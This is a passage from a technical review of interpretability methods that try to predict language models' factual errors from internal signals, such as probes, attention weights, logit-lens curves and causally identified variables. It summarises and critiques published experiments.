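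A variant of KEEN replaces the raw vectors with their logit-lens readings, which partly shows what the probe relies on. It does about as well as the original, and even a version restricted to 50 tokens reaches correlations of 0.48 to 0.64. For Vicuna 13B, strong readings for "Movie" and "athlet" raise the predicted accuracy, while fragments such as "adow" and "istol" lower it. Gottesman and Geva suggest that the fragments indicate gaps in the model's knowledge, which is what we would expect from weak enrichment.

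But "Movie" also identifies a type of subject. Vicuna correctly answered 71% of the questions about the Telugu film *Attarintiki Daredi*, compared with an average of 45% for all subjects. Questions about films may be easier to guess. A probe that had learned that pattern would predict accuracy on new films without measuring how much the model has retrieved about them.

### One score for many questions

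KEEN gives each subject one score, so it cannot predict which questions about that subject the model will get wrong. In Gottesman and Geva's example, the probe might estimate that the model will answer questions about Napoleon correctly 55% of the time, but it can't predict whether the model will correctly name the military academy he attended.

This limit lowers AUROC even for a probe that makes no mistakes about subjects. Suppose a model gets four of five questions right about the Colosseum and one of five about Wawel Castle, and a probe outputs the exact error rate for each building. The five errors and five correct answers make 25 pairs. The probe ranks 16 pairs correctly, those that match a Wawel error with a correct Colosseum answer. Eight pairs come from the same building and are ties, which count as half. In the last pair, the Colosseum error gets a lower risk score than the correct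 Wawel answer. AUROC is therefore (16 + 4)/25, or 0.80.

With many subjects whose accuracies $p$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the maximum is

$$\int_0^1 2p\,\bigl[1-(1-p)^2\bigr]\,dp = \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 0.83.$$

If the model is equally accurate on every subject, the maximum AUROC drops to 0.5. KEEN's estimates are imperfect, so its AUROC on single questions would be below the maximum.

The relation matters even when the model knows nothing about the subject. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 200 prompts about invented subjects for each of 15 relations, where the right response was always to decline. The models made up answers much more often for some relations than for others, although a score based on the subject alone should rate all the invented names as about equally risky.

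Lu and colleagues had predicted this from a property they call linearity. For each relation, they used real facts to fit a linear map (a matrix plus a constant) from subject vectors $s$ to object vectors $o$. They then measured how far the map's output $\hat{o}$ improved on the untouched subject vector for facts they had held out:

$$\Delta\cos = \text{average of } \bigl[\cos(\hat{o}, o) - \cos(s, o)\bigr].$$

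The relation between a landmark and its country has a linearity score of 0.94, while the relation between a company and its CEO scores 0.62. One hypothesis is that a model can get from nearly any landmark's vector to some country, even if the landmark doesn't exist. For example, one model placed the invented Tedoso Hall in the United States. Across 15 relations, linearity correlated with the rate of made-up answers at 0.58 to 0.84, depending on the model. These figures are rough because there are so few relations, and a measured correlation of 0.58 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.84.

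For real subjects, by contrast, when the models did answer, they were more often right on the more linear relations. A forecast would therefore have to combine the subject with the relation, because the same relation can raise the risk of error for an unknown landmark and lower it for a well-known one.

### Counting attributes directly

KEEN measures enrichment indirectly, through weights fitted to a model's successes and failures. A more direct measure is the attributes rate, which Geva and colleagues calculated as the share of top logit-lens tokens that are related to the subject. It doesn't require training on errors, so a researcher could set a threshold in advance and predict a mistake whenever the rate falls below it.

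No published study appears to have tested whether weak subject enrichment predicts a model's errors. Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, so their results don't show whether enrichment is any weaker before wrong ones.

The attributes rate would need some changes before it could be tested as a predictor of errors. It requires Wikipedia text about the subject, which will often contain the answer, so it is not truly answer-blind. A subject with a two-line article offers few words to match, so its rate would be low whatever the model had retrieved. The rate would therefore partly measure popularity. A subject's name can also reveal its attributes. In GPT-J, the best single token in the name had an average rate of 28.6% before the first layer had processed it. A fair test would compare subjects with equally long articles and similar page views, and would subtract the part of the rate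 that comes from the name alone.

### Features for known and unknown names

Another group of researchers looked for the point at which a model registers that it doesn't recognise a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, d_j + b.$$

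Most activations $a_j$ are zero for any given input. Researchers can often work out what a direction $d_j$ represents from the inputs that activate it. Such a direction is called a feature.

Ferrando and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. They searched for features that were active at the end of the name far more often for one group than for the other, and kept those that did so for all four types. In Gemma 2 2B, the best feature for unknown entities responds to the misspelled name "Michael Joordan", the invented film "20 Angry Men" and the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". They also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the unknown-entity features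 were active more often.

These features also affect the model's behavior. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the feature on a known name made the extraction heads attend less to that name, so the feature can interfere with extraction even when the subject's attributes are present. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter version, and the vector added to strengthen the feature was large, about twice the length of the vector it was added to.

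The result has limits as a forecast of errors. Discarding the entities in the middle removes the half-known names, which are the hardest to predict. The response to "Joordan" also suggests that the feature detects unfamiliar strings, since a model might well still retrieve facts about Jordan from a misspelling. To separate wrong answers from right ones, Ferrando and colleagues ran a new search and found a different feature. It reached an AUROC of 0.73 in Gemma 2B, but they read it after the whole question, so it does not show that the name alone is enough to predict an error.

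### The half-familiar name

A similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic, may explain why models make errors about names they only half know. Researchers who traced its circuits found a group of "can't answer" features that are active by default when a user asks a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them, and features for known entities suppress them. The model answers "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says it has no record of Michael Batkin when asked the same question about him. When the researchers switched on the known-entity features for Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport.

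The circuit can also misfire without interference. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them enough made the model decline to answer. Apparently his name activated these features enough to switch off the refusal, even though the model couldn't recall a paper of his. This is a single case. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the traced circuit is only part of the mechanism.

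If this account is roughly right, a chat model's factual errors are concentrated among moderately familiar names. The model refuses questions about unknown names, which doesn't count as a factual error, and it mostly answers correctly about well-known ones. A predictor that treats the least familiar names as the riskiest would therefore give its highest scores to questions that the model declines.

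Models differ in how often they make up facts about unfamiliar names. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested newer models on 100 entities that do not exist. GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. An unfamiliar name therefore predicts fabrication well in Llama 4 Scout but poorly in GPT-5.4, even if both models are equally good at detecting unfamiliar names.

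### Recognising a name without getting the facts right

*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) is the clearest test of whether familiarity predicts errors. Brzezinka studied four Polish models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. He compared 42 famous athletes with 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented ones, and did the same for cities, writers and musicians. He asked the models who or what each subject was, and read their internal states before they began to answer.

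A linear probe separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 in every model, even the smallest. It separated famous from obscure real athletes equally well, so the oddness of invented names can't explain the result.

To measure accuracy, Brzezinka sampled five answers about each of 42 famous athletes and counted how many athletes each model described without a significant error all five times. The smallest model did so for 6 athletes and the largest for 33. A typical mistake was to add an invented achievement to a correct description, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. In 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes, the models refused only twice and hedged only once.

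Among the famous athletes, the probe's AUROC for telling bad answers from good ones ranged from 0.58 to 0.93 over the eight comparisons that had enough of both. The 0.93 came from the largest model and rests on only nine athletes with errors. In three of the eight comparisons, the probe did no better than one trained on shuffled labels. Picking the best layer also inflates all of these scores. On the larger sample of 84 names, probes trained on shuffled labels could reach 0.70 to 0.74 when the best layer was picked. These models may contain a weak signal of accuracy, but it is much weaker than the signal of familiarity.

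A forecast based on the name can easily tell Lewandowski from an invented footballer, but it doesn't reveal whether the model will get Lewandowski's titles right. The strength of the subject's vector may not reveal this either. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3 8B, it is about as high before associated hallucinations, which are wrong answers that draw on the model's associations with the subject, as before correct answers.

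Layer depth might help separate enrichment from familiarity. In the Bielik models, the familiarity probe already performs close to its best about a fifth of the way through the network. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) found that the layers just before the middle are best for predicting whether an entity occurred in a model's training data. In GPT-2, by contrast, the attributes rate keeps rising well past the middle.

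Gottesman and Geva found that KEEN works better in the upper layers than in the first three, but familiarity may also be hard to read in those early layers, so this result may not show whether KEEN measures familiarity or enrichment. Comparing KEEN at 30% and 75% of the way through the layers would be more informative. A probe that measured only familiarity should do about equally well at both depths, while one that measured enrichment should improve as the attributes accumulate.

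## Does failed attribute extraction show before the answer is given?

Attribute extraction depends on the relation as well as the name, so a signal from it could rate a question about Napoleon's military academy as riskier than one about his birthplace, which a score based on the name alone could not do. It could also detect more errors than a signal from enrichment, at least in Llama-2-7B-chat, where Yu and colleagues assigned 68.1% of errors to the late site. If the signal detected those errors perfectly but was no better than chance on the rest, its AUROC would be about 0.84, by the same formula as for enrichment.

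### Attention to the constraints

In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) tried to forecast errors from attention weights alone. Their method, SAT Probe, treats a question as a set of constraints on the answer. A request for a book by Ernest Hemingway published between 1923 and 1939 has two constraints, the author and the period. Each constraint consists of some words in the prompt and a check on the answer, and an answer that fails any check is a factual error. A question about which city the Colosseum is in has only one constraint, and the words in that constraint are the subject's name, "Colosseum".

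At the last position of the prompt, every attention head in every layer gives some weight to the constraint's words. If the constraint has several tokens, SAT Probe takes the largest weight, because the token that matters isn't always the last. In the name of the basketball player Kelly Oubre Jr., for example, "Jr." gets very little attention and "Oubre" gets the most. Llama-2 7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, which makes 1,024 numbers per constraint. A logistic regression turns them into the probability that the answer satisfies constraint $k$:

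$$\hat{p}_k = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_{\ell,h} w_{\ell,h}\,A_k^{\ell,h} + b\Bigr).$$

Here $A_k^{\ell,h}$ is the weight that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the constraint, and $w_{\ell,h}$ and $b$ come from training on scored answers. For a question with several constraints, the probabilities are multiplied:

$$\hat{P}(\text{correct}) = \prod_k \hat{p}_k.$$

If the probe gives 0.8 for the Hemingway constraint and 0.5 for the period constraint, multiplying them gives an estimated 40% chance that the answer is correct. This treats the constraints as independent, which is only roughly true, since a book the model invented fails both.

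SAT Probe is answer-blind, and it doesn't even need the model's answer. It does need someone to mark the constraint's words in each prompt.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested it on ten datasets with over 40,000 prompts, using Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They repeated each test on ten random splits into training and test questions. These are the AUROC values for the largest model:

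| What the question asks for | Share correct | Popularity | Confidence | SAT Probe | SAT Probe and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball player's year of birth | 66% | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Football team's founding year | 38% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Film's director | 86% | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Song's performer | 44% | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Person's citizenship | 69% | – | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
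| Organisation's headquarters | 66% | – | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Person's mother tongue | 46% | – | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Book by a given author from a given period | 17% | – | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Nobel laureate from a given city | 21% | – | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Word with a given first and last letter | 36% | – | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

In 30 comparisons, covering three models on ten datasets, confidence had the higher AUROC in 17 and SAT Probe in 12, with one tie. Combining them usually did best, so the two signals must catch partly different errors. Llama-2 70B, for example, got 34% of the birth years wrong. Among the fifth of answers that SAT Probe rated riskiest, 73% were wrong, compared with 6% of the fifth it rated safest. Confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more sharply, with error rates of 88% and 1% in the same two groups of its own ranking.

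The near-perfect score on mother tongues is somewhat suspect. The 7B model got 48% of these questions right and the two larger models 46%. A model ten times the size should know more people's native languages, so many of the errors may come from the prompt or the marking. Yuksekgonul and colleagues accepted an answer only if it began with exactly the expected tokens, which they acknowledge adds noise. A reply that started "the French language" would have been marked wrong. So the probe could have learned to detect prompts that lead to awkward phrasing.

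SAT Probe has two practical advantages over confidence. It can indicate which constraint the answer fails, whereas confidence gives a single number for the whole answer. It can also predict errors early. In the 7B and 13B models, attention weights from the first half of the layers predicted errors about as well as weights from all of them, so a user could halve the running time on answers that are likely to be wrong by stopping the computation there. In the 70B model, stopping early made the predictions slightly less accurate.

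### What weak attention measures

SAT Probe's early warning is useful, but it makes the probe harder to interpret as a detector of failed extraction. Attribute extraction happens in the upper layers, so if attention weights from the lower half of the network are enough to predict errors, most of the signal is present before the model extracts the attribute.

That earlier signal may be familiarity with the name. Yuksekgonul and colleagues could predict a basketball player's popularity from the attention weights, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 on players outside the training set. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened an unknown-entity feature, extraction heads attended less to a known name, which suggests that attention could fall because the model fails to recognise the name. SAT Probe did beat popularity in all 12 comparisons where both were available. But the measure of popularity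 was the number of links on the subject's Wikidata page, which is only a rough guide to how often the model saw the name in training, and attention could be a better one.

You also can't tell from an attention weight what information a head carries to the last position. A head could attend strongly to "Alhambra" and bring back "Seville", the wrong city. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried a second version of the probe that uses the size of the vector each head contributes. It did about as well, but a vector's size doesn't indicate its content either. They also saw errors where the model attended strongly to the constraint.

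If SAT Probe measured one general step of recall, a single set of weights should work for every relation. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained one probe on half of each single-constraint dataset and tested it on the other half. With this shared probe, average AUROC over the seven relations fell only from 0.82 to 0.80 in the 7B model, but from 0.80 to 0.74 in the 70B model. On football teams, the shared probe for the 70B model scored 0.71, below the 0.76 for popularity. All seven relations appeared in the probe's training data, so a new relation would be a harder test. The drop means that the rule "weak attention predicts an error" is incomplete, but it doesn't refute the recall account, since different heads may extract different attributes.

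Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that stronger attention goes with correct answers, but they note that the opposite result would also have seemed reasonable beforehand. A model might, for instance, attend more to a name when it fails to retrieve the fact. The regression would have worked with either result, because it learns the sign of every weight from scored answers. SAT Probe's forecasts do hold on new questions, then, but they give little support to the recall account.

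Later studies could contradict the predicted direction, and the two relevant ones have conflicting results. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) found more attention to the words that express a constraint in correct runs than in incorrect ones, in all six models with usable measurements. The paper measured this attention from the position of the response, so it wouldn't give advance warning of an error, and the paper presents the link only as a correlation.

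*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Its prompts take the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where X is false. In all ten models, attention from the end of the prompt to the false claim was higher when the model answered wrongly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. The difference remained after adjusting for the claim's length. Plausibly, the model starts judging whether X is true instead of whether the speaker believes it. More attention to a phrase probably helps only when the phrase leads to the right answer.

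### One fact in two wordings

KEEN and SAT Probe compare questions about different subjects, so detecting obscure names can improve their predictions. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, removed much of this advantage by looking for facts that a model got right in one wording and wrong in another. They wrote several templates for each relation in CounterFact, producing over 30,000 prompts for Llama-2-7B-chat. The model completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics. When the prompt asked for Barrow's professional field and ended with "It is", the model generated a statement that his field was not clear from the biographical information.

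In such a pair, the model has evidently learned the fact, and the subject is equally famous in both prompts. A signal based only on Barrow's popularity could not distinguish them.

Jiang and colleagues read the last position at every layer with the logit lens and the tuned lens. In successful prompts, the tuned lens usually showed the right token gaining probability around layer 20 of 32. In failing prompts, that rise was mostly missing. Averaged over relations, the right token ranked first at some layer before the output in 78% of successful prompts and 31% of failing ones. Failed extraction is therefore the more common pattern in failing prompts, but in about three out of ten the right token reached first place and then lost it. The late MLP sublayers seem largely responsible, since they lowered the right token's score and raised the wrong one's.

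Unlike the analysis above, their error detector does not need the true answer. It takes the first token the model outputs and tracks that token's probability across the layers. A linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary, then labels the resulting curve as correct or hallucinated. If the model answered "Seville" instead of "Granada", the detector would use only the curve for "Seville". With the curves from both lenses, it reached an accuracy of 0.88 on the 7B and 13B Llama chat models, 0.87 on OPT-6.7B and 0.82 on Pythia-6.9B.

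Under the tuned lens, wrong output tokens, unlike right ones, often have some probability from the first layers and never show a clear jump. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as the model guessing before it has finished processing the question.

Part of the pattern may simply reflect which word the reply starts with. When they sorted about 200 errors by hand, only a little over half named a wrong entity. The rest were uncertain or irrelevant replies, like the one about Barrow, which tend to start with common words such as "not". Very common tokens dominate early lens readings anyway. The detector may therefore have learned to tell common words from names, which would not help it tell one name from another, such as "Seville" from "Granada".

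The accuracy figures are also hard to judge. Jiang and colleagues don't give the share of errors among the test curves, so it is unclear how well a detector would do by always giving the more common label. They shuffled all the curves and tested on a random fifth, so the same templates occurred in training and testing, and some templates may fail more often than others. The curve also ends at or near the output layer, where the token's probability is the model's confidence in it. They did not test confidence alone, so it is impossible to tell how much the earlier layers add.

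The detector gives its warning later than SAT Probe does, because the curve to draw isn't known until the model has finished computing its first token. A system could still withhold that token and stop generating the answer.

### Readable but not selected

In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Valeria Ruscio and Keiran Thompson give the most detailed analysis of answers that a model reaches but doesn't output. They separate two questions about the first token of the true answer. The "read" question is whether an intermediate state favours that token over decoys of the same kind, such as "Granada" over other cities for the Alhambra. The "write" question is whether the output layer then ranks the token first, excluding function words such as "the".

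They used the logit lens, the tuned lens and a trained probe to test whether the right token could be read from a model's hidden states when it failed. In eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, the logit lens recovered the right token in 23–42% of failures. When they repeated the experiment on five Qwen3 models, the logit lens recovered it in 27–33% of failures, the tuned lens in 34–41% and the probe in 25–28%.

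As a control, Ruscio and Thompson trained another probe on shuffled labels. It still classified about 12–14% of the Qwen3 failures as readable, so around half of the real probe's successes may be due to chance. The three tools also often disagreed about which failures were readable. In the first eight models, all three agreed on only about 10–16% of failures.

Other evidence also suggests that models often have the right answer available when they give a wrong one. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* adds up the probability of all the tokens that express the correct answer at the point where the model commits to an answer. In instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, the correct answer had substantial probability in 16–47% of hallucinations, and this share rose with model size.

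To study why the right token loses, Ruscio and Thompson use the selection margin,

$$m = z_a - z_b,$$

where $z_a$ is the final logit of the true answer's first token and $z_b$ is the logit of its strongest rival. They call $z_a$ the answer's support. If "Granada" has a logit of 12 and "Seville" 15, the margin is −3 and the model says "Seville".

A negative margin means that the first token is wrong, so the margin predicts that error with an AUROC of 1 by definition. But computing the margin requires the true answer. The closest measurement that doesn't is the gap between the model's two highest-scoring tokens, which is a form of confidence. Readability also requires the true answer, so it is a way to sort failures after marking them, like Yu and colleagues' two categories.

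Ruscio and Thompson also looked for the source of the missing support, using facts that a model got right in one wording and wrong in another. They copied the outputs of the MLP sublayers in the last quarter of the network from the successful prompt into the failing one. This produced the right first token in 50–90% of cases, depending on the model, compared with at most 10% when the outputs came from a different fact. Copying the late attention outputs was less reliable and did clearly better than copying them from a different fact in only two of the eight models, though each model had only 18 to 45 failures to test.

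Like Jiang and colleagues' results, this suggests that late MLPs often determine whether the model gives the right answer. But extraction can happen before the last quarter of the network, and copying attention and MLP outputs from a band of middle layers also repaired 39–74% of the failures. Though these experiments don't rule out attention as a cause, they suggest that a detector using only attention will miss some errors that arise later.

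Another influence is a default preference that doesn't depend on the question. Ruscio and Thompson averaged the final states over all their questions and checked which of the two tokens the average favoured. In about two thirds or more of the failures, it favoured the wrong one, and this preference was related to how common the tokens are. But removing the direction associated with word frequency corrected hardly any answers, about 1% in the Qwen3 models. A strong default preference for the model's own answer could be an answer-blind warning sign, although common answers are often right.

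### A prediction that cannot fail

Ruscio and Thompson then tested whether more support would be enough to correct the answer. They edited the final state so that the true answer's support matched the median for successful answers. In the first eight models, this put the right token first in 83–92% of failures, while a random edit did so in fewer than 1%. When they lowered the target to the 25th percentile, the edit worked in 32–82% of failures. The result therefore depends on what level of support is treated as typical of successful answers.

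The right first token often didn't lead to the right answer. In the Qwen3 models, the edit repaired the first token in 47–85% of failures, but only 21–37% of the full answers were then correct. For instance, a model that should output "San Diego" might produce "San" and continue with "Francisco".

Some failures resist the edit, and a simple rule called the excess criterion picks them out almost perfectly. Let $h$ be the final state, with $w_a$ and $w_b$ the output vectors of the true answer and its rival, so that $z_a = w_a \cdot h$ and $z_b = w_b \cdot h$. The smallest change that raises the answer's logit to a target $\tau$ is

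$$h' = h + \frac{\tau - z_a}{\lVert w_a\rVert^2}\,w_a.$$

Multiplying by $w_a$ confirms that the new logit is $\tau$. The edit also moves the rival, because the output vectors of two similar words usually overlap. Multiplying by $w_b$ gives the rival's new logit,

$$z_b' = z_b + \kappa\,(\tau - z_a), \qquad \kappa = \frac{w_a \cdot w_b}{\lVert w_a\rVert^2}.$$

The excess is the rival's remaining lead, $z_b' - \tau$. If it is positive, the rival still beats the true answer after the edit. Here are two invented failures with a target of 17 and an overlap $\kappa$ of 0.2:

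| | Alhambra | Wawel Castle |
|---|---|---|
| True answer's logit | 12 (Granada) | 12 (Kraków) |
| Rival's logit | 15 (Seville) | 18 (Warsaw) |
| True answer's logit after the edit | 17 | 17 |
| Rival's logit after the edit | 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 16 | 18 + 0.2 × 5 = 19 |
| Excess | −1 | +2 |
| Top token after the edit | Granada | Warsaw |

The edit always fails when the excess is positive. When the excess is negative, the edit works unless a third token, such as "Córdoba", ranks first. As expected, every failure with a positive excess stayed wrong after the edit. In the smallest Qwen3 model, 50.7% of failures had a positive excess and 53.0% stayed wrong, so a third token accounts for the 2.3-point difference. In the largest model, the figures were 14.3% and 14.6%.

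The criterion predicts only the effect of an edit on answers already known to be wrong, and it needs the true answer to compute $z_a$, so it does not forecast errors. The result also follows from the algebra, as Ruscio and Thompson point out, and would hold however models recall facts. The share of failures with a positive excess is the informative finding, because the algebra does not determine it. That share fell as the Qwen3 models grew, so strengthening the right answer alone could repair a greater share of errors in the larger models.

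Whether an answer was readable with the logit lens was a poor guide to whether the edit could repair the failure. Ruscio and Thompson matched readable and unreadable failures with similar starting margins. In Llama 3.1 8B, the edit repaired 75% of the readable failures and 92% of the unreadable ones. The readable answers started closer to the target, so the edit moved them less.

Such measurements are easy to get wrong. Before the output layer, these models rescale the final state and multiply each coordinate by a learned weight, but the code for an earlier version of the paper did this twice. Applying the weights a second time can change which token ranks first. In the Qwen3 models, the faulty states gave the same top token as the model itself for only 0–34% of prompts, compared with 98–100% after the correction.

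The earlier version divided models into two types, those in which the right answer had too little support and those in which the rival answer had too much. In the October 2026 revision, Ruscio and Thompson withdraw this division and the earlier result for Qwen2.5-3B. In the corrected analysis, raising the right answer's support repairs 91% of that model's failures, a similar share to the other models. Ruscio and Thompson also changed the prompts and the sets of failures, so the coding error may not explain the whole difference between the two versions' results.

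Comparing the recomputed top token with the model's actual output exposes the mistake, and this check doesn't require knowing the true answers. The excess criterion could not have exposed it, because its algebra holds for any vector, including one the model never uses.

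## Do causally identified variables predict errors on unfamiliar kinds of prompt?

KEEN, SAT Probe and the lens detector from Jiang and colleagues all learn from scored answers and were tested mainly on prompts like their training prompts, so they could fail when the format changes. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether knowing the mechanism helps. They looked for the part of a model's state that determines its answers to familiar prompts, then used it to predict errors on prompts in a different format.

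Using causally identified variables to predict errors assumes that a model which answers a whole class of questions well does so by one systematic procedure. If that procedure also produced the answer to an unfamiliar prompt, the answer is probably right. Otherwise, it is more likely to be wrong. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of AI training, recommends testing explanations of models in general this way, by altering the inputs so that the supposed mechanism should still work but rival shortcuts should not, and checking whether the explanation predicts what happens.

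### Finding a variable inside the model

The method starts from a high-level causal model, a simple diagram of the steps by which the network might solve the task. For the question of which country a city is in, the diagram is a chain:

$$\text{city} \rightarrow \text{country} \rightarrow \text{answer}.$$

Other tasks need more variables. In the PriceTag task, the model must decide whether a price lies between two bounds. One variable records whether the price is above the lower bound, another whether it is below the upper bound, and the answer is yes only if both are true.

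*Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents causal abstraction as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The theory defines when such a diagram faithfully summarises a network. Roughly, changing a variable in the diagram must affect the answer in the same way as changing the matching part of the network.

Researchers check this with interchange interventions, in which they copy part of the model's internal state from its run on a source prompt into its run on a base prompt. In an example from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the dataset of city questions, the base prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the source prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". If the copied part holds the continent, the model should now answer "Asia". If it holds only the continent, copying it into the run on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French".

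It is hard to know which part to copy, because a variable need not sit in any single coordinate of the vector. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two internal units compute

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2,$$

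and it outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. On the base input (0, 1) the sum is 0.60, so the output is "false". Suppose a researcher guesses that $h_1$ holds the first input, and copies it from the source (1, 1), where its value is 0.60. The sum rises to 1.54 and the output is still "false". But if the first input had really changed to 1, both inputs would be 1 and the output would be "true", so the guess was wrong. The combination $0.94\,h_1 + 0.34\,h_2$ does equal the first input. Copying only the component along that direction raises the sum to 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

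Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in the same paper, finds such directions by training. With $Q$ as a matrix whose rows are perpendicular directions of length one, the intervention is

$$h' = h_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}}).$$

This replaces the base's component within the chosen subspace and leaves everything else unchanged. For each pair of prompts, the high-level causal model determines what the answer should be after the replacement, which for the city questions is the country of the source city. DAS keeps the language model's weights fixed and adjusts $Q$ to make that answer as probable as possible.

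Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions that produce the answer the diagram predicts. A value of 1 means the subspace controls the answer exactly as the variable in the diagram would.

The search for a causal variable sometimes fails, and then no forecast can be based on that variable. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a version of DAS to look for the carried digit in two versions of a model that adds four-digit numbers. On held-out problems, interchange accuracy was only 1.6% for one version and 12.5% for the other.

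A high score is also limited evidence that the network implements the algorithm in the diagram. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, researchers can map any network to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated. DAS avoids this by allowing only linear subspaces, but that restriction assumes that models store the relevant information in such subspaces. Predicting errors is a useful further check because the search for $Q$ doesn't optimize for it.

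### From the variable to a forecast

Huang and colleagues' main method is counterfactual simulation. Suppose the model has answered "Poland" to a prompt about Kraków, and nobody has marked the answer. A researcher takes the part of the internal state that should hold Kraków's country and inserts it into several other prompts, about cities whose countries the model is known to get right. The score is the share of these prompts for which the model now gives the same answer as it gave to the test prompt:

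$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of known prompts that now produce the test prompt's answer}}{\text{number of known prompts}}.$$

Here are three invented cases. The known prompts are about Lyon, Osaka, Nairobi and Toronto.

| Test city | Model's answer | Answers to the four known prompts after the insertion | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraków | Poland | Poland, Poland, Poland, Poland | 1 |
| Tilburg | Suriname | Netherlands, Netherlands, Belgium, Netherlands | 0 |
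| Zipaquirá | Mexico | Mexico, Peru, Mexico, Kenya | 0.5 |

The signal is answer-blind because filling in this table requires true answers only for the four known prompts, not for the three test cities. A low score predicts an error. In the Tilburg case, the state at the city's name seems to encode the right country, but the model answered with another. In the Zipaquirá case, the state doesn't clearly encode any one country. A city whose state clearly encoded the wrong country would get a high score, because the known prompts would all produce the same wrong answer.

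Using several known prompts separates the variable from its surroundings. If $V$ is the variable and $B$ stands for everything else in the state, the method estimates

$$P(\text{answer} \mid V) = \mathbb{E}_B\bigl[P(\text{answer} \mid V, B)\bigr]$$

by averaging over the surroundings that the known prompts supply. The model's own later layers turn the variable into words, in prompts where they are known to work, so this measurement avoids the distortions of the logit lens. In a second version of the score, the researcher doesn't compare whole answers but averages the log-probability that the known prompts now give to the first tokens of the test answer.

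Counterfactual simulation is closer than SAT Probe to a genuine prediction from a mechanism, because it fixes in advance whether a high score indicates a right or a wrong answer and needs no wrong answers for training. SAT Probe learns from errors whether strong attention is a good or a bad sign. Known errors still had some influence on counterfactual simulation, because Huang and colleagues chose the layer and the subspace size partly by AUROC on a validation set. That set contained only prompts in the ordinary format, so errors on altered prompts did not affect these choices.

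Their other method, value probing, takes less compute because it requires no insertions, and it can run before the model has produced an answer. They train a linear classifier, only on prompts that the model answered correctly, to identify the variable's value (such as Poland or Japan) from the subspace. For a new prompt, the score is the probability of the classifier's most likely value. The score should be low if the model's internal state lies between two countries or far from all of them.

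### City questions in altered formats

Huang and colleagues tested these methods mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Meta. The five tasks were the city questions from RAVEL, PriceTag, picking out the name that a sentence doesn't repeat, multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and obeying an instruction to pretend not to know about Harry Potter. For each task, they wrote two altered formats that lowered the model's accuracy without changing the task. Half the answers in every test set were right, and they repeated each test on three samples.

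Only the city task involves factual recall. The prompt uses a common data format to list an example city with its country, then a second city whose country the model must fill in. The dataset has 3,125 cities in 158 countries, excluding disputed cases, and the model got 90% of the questions right. The intervention worked best at the last token of the second city's name, in layers 13 and 14 of 32. According to the recall account, this is where the enriched subject should be. But the example has already shown that the answer should be a country, so enrichment here could be more selective than it is in "The Colosseum is in the city of".

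In one altered format, the labels for "city" and "country" are in Japanese, and the example is a city in Japan. In the other, the prompt gives two examples, both from Suriname. These are the AUROC values:

| Signal | Ordinary format | Japanese labels | Examples from Suriname |
|---|---|---|---|
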